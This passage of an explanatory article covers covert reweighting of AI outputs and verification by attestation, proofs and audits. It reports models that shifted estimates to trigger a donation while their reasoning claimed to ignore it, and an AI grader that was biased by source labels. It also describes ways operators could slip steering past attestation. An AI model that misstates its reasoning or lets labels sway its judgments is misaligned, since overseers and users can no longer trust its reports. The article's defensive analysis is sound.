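An auditor could easily mistake such a slant for company policy. It benefits one party, appears when a particular company comes up, and can change which sources the assistant cites without making any single answer look wrong.

The same models also showed biases with no obvious commercial value. Betley and colleagues asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. On a scale where 0 means the donation has no effect on the estimates and 1 means every estimate falls on the side that triggers it, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. Claude models often revised their estimates until they triggered the donation, while stating in their reasoning that they were ignoring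 it. A company has little reason to add this behaviour through a serving policy, so training is a more plausible source.

The study doesn't prove this for every bias it found. The researchers inferred most of the values from the models' behaviour, and Camargo's proposition applies to their data too, so no one can rule out hidden reweighting from a closed model's outputs. A company could also have trained the preference deliberately. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, partly because they developed most of the tasks on Claude models first.

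Another of their experiments shows why a grader shouldn't know where each answer came from. They asked Claude Code, a coding agent, to pick the best of four answers to mathematical proof questions. One model had written all four, but the file labelled them as coming from different models. The agent chose answers labelled "claude-opus-3" 37% of the time and those labelled "gpt-4o" 26% of the time. On a second set of questions, telling the agent to load only the questions and answers removed the bias.

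### What a signed record would prove

A company could let outsiders check what it runs instead of leaving them to infer it from the answers. Camargo proposes a signed record with this content:

$$R = \text{Sign}_K\left(H(\theta), H(\mathcal{I}), H(S), H(C), t\right)$$

The hash function $H$ turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The record contains the time $t$ and fingerprints of the weights $\theta$, the reweighting policy $\mathcal{I}$, the sampler settings $S$ and the serving code $C$. The signing key is $K$.

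The signature should come from hardware that the company can't easily override. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that isolates a program from the machine's operator. When it starts, the hardware computes fingerprints of the software and signs them with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in, a process called attestation. A customer can check the signature and compare the fingerprints with published ones before sending a prompt.

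If the weights and code are public, anyone can confirm that the code contains no reweighting step. If the policy is secret, the record can still help identify the cause of a shift. If brand A's share rises on a day when $H(\mathcal{I})$ is the only fingerprint that changes, the new reweighting policy is the likely cause, provided that the record covers everything else that could affect the answers, including system prompts and web search.

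Complete coverage is difficult because the hardware measures only what it loads at the start, and model weights are loaded from disk later. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells attested AI services, solves this by including the weights' fingerprint in the measured start-up settings. The operating system then checks every block of the weights against that fingerprint and refuses any that don't match. According to the company, this makes initial loading about 80% slower on fast disks but doesn't slow text generation.

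A promoted list would need the same protection. If the attested code could fetch a new list over the network, the company could change the steering every day without changing the record. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, advises auditors to look for gaps like this, where the operator can change what runs without the attestation showing it.

### Attestation in practice

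Several services already use attestation, mainly to protect privacy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for the user's device. Apple promised to publish the measurements of all its server software in a log from which nobody can delete entries unnoticed. Users' devices send data only to servers that attest to running software listed in the log. Any reweighting code on those servers would have to be in the software that Apple publishes for inspection, although Apple releases only some of the source code.

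Cohere launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. An auditor could also search that software for a reweighting step. TRACE, a new Linux Foundation standard, covers policies more directly, because its signed records list the software that an AI agent ran and the policies that applied to it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*.

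Attestation helps only if the service uses it. Miller describes a breached server that was running in a bypass mode meant for developers and reports that professional audits of this software are rare. Customers also have to trust the hardware, because a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has stolen the key from the chip (Help Net Security, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026).

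Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for trusted hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a response came from it without revealing the weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the proofs took 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as processing the same text normally. The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens and proves the output of an integer version of the model without random sampling. A mismatch between that output and an ordinary service's reply isn't evidence of steering, because ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic and usually sample at random. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192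 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the integer model's top choice at every position.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a system that works with ordinary arithmetic and also commits the provider to its hidden prompts and sampling rule. By default, the system tolerates violations of the sampling rule in up to almost half the tokens. A bias of 0.5 would pass, because it changes at most about 12% of token choices, and far fewer in text with many predictable tokens. Lowering the limit to 10% would require about 2,070 checks per proof instead of 315, and the system would still miss most mild steering. Song states explicitly that the system is not meant to protect against small nudges to the sampling.

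### Why a valid record can describe an unfair policy

A fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents of a secret file. Tinfoil explains that when weights are private, customers can verify only that they get the same model every time. Similarly, they could verify only that a secret promoted list had stayed the same. A company that had favoured brand A since launch would pass every check, because it would be following the policy it had committed to.

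Publishing the policy would reveal the promotion, but people would still have to decide whether it is acceptable. Camargo stresses that attestation can show which policy ran but not whether it is politically neutral or commercially fair. For example, a rule that makes "ask your pharmacist" more likely in answers about medicines could both protect patients and bring customers to pharmacies.

A company that wants to keep its policy secret could let an auditor test it in a protected environment. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how an auditing program can examine private weights there and issue a certificate linking the weights' fingerprint to a result, such as a benchmark score. A user who cannot see the weights can then check that the service runs the audited ones. An auditor could extend this to a reweighting policy by asking the complete service mirrored questions about competing brands.

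Such audits appear to be practical. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test on a model with about 744 billion parameters. The protected environment slowed the model by 5% to 7% in ordinary use, and by 33% to 38% when the auditors also recorded its internal values. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, measured the larger slowdown on a platform sold by Tinfoil, which published both figures. A brand audit needs only the model's answers, so its slowdown should be closer to the lower figure, but its certificate would cover only the subjects that the auditor asked about.
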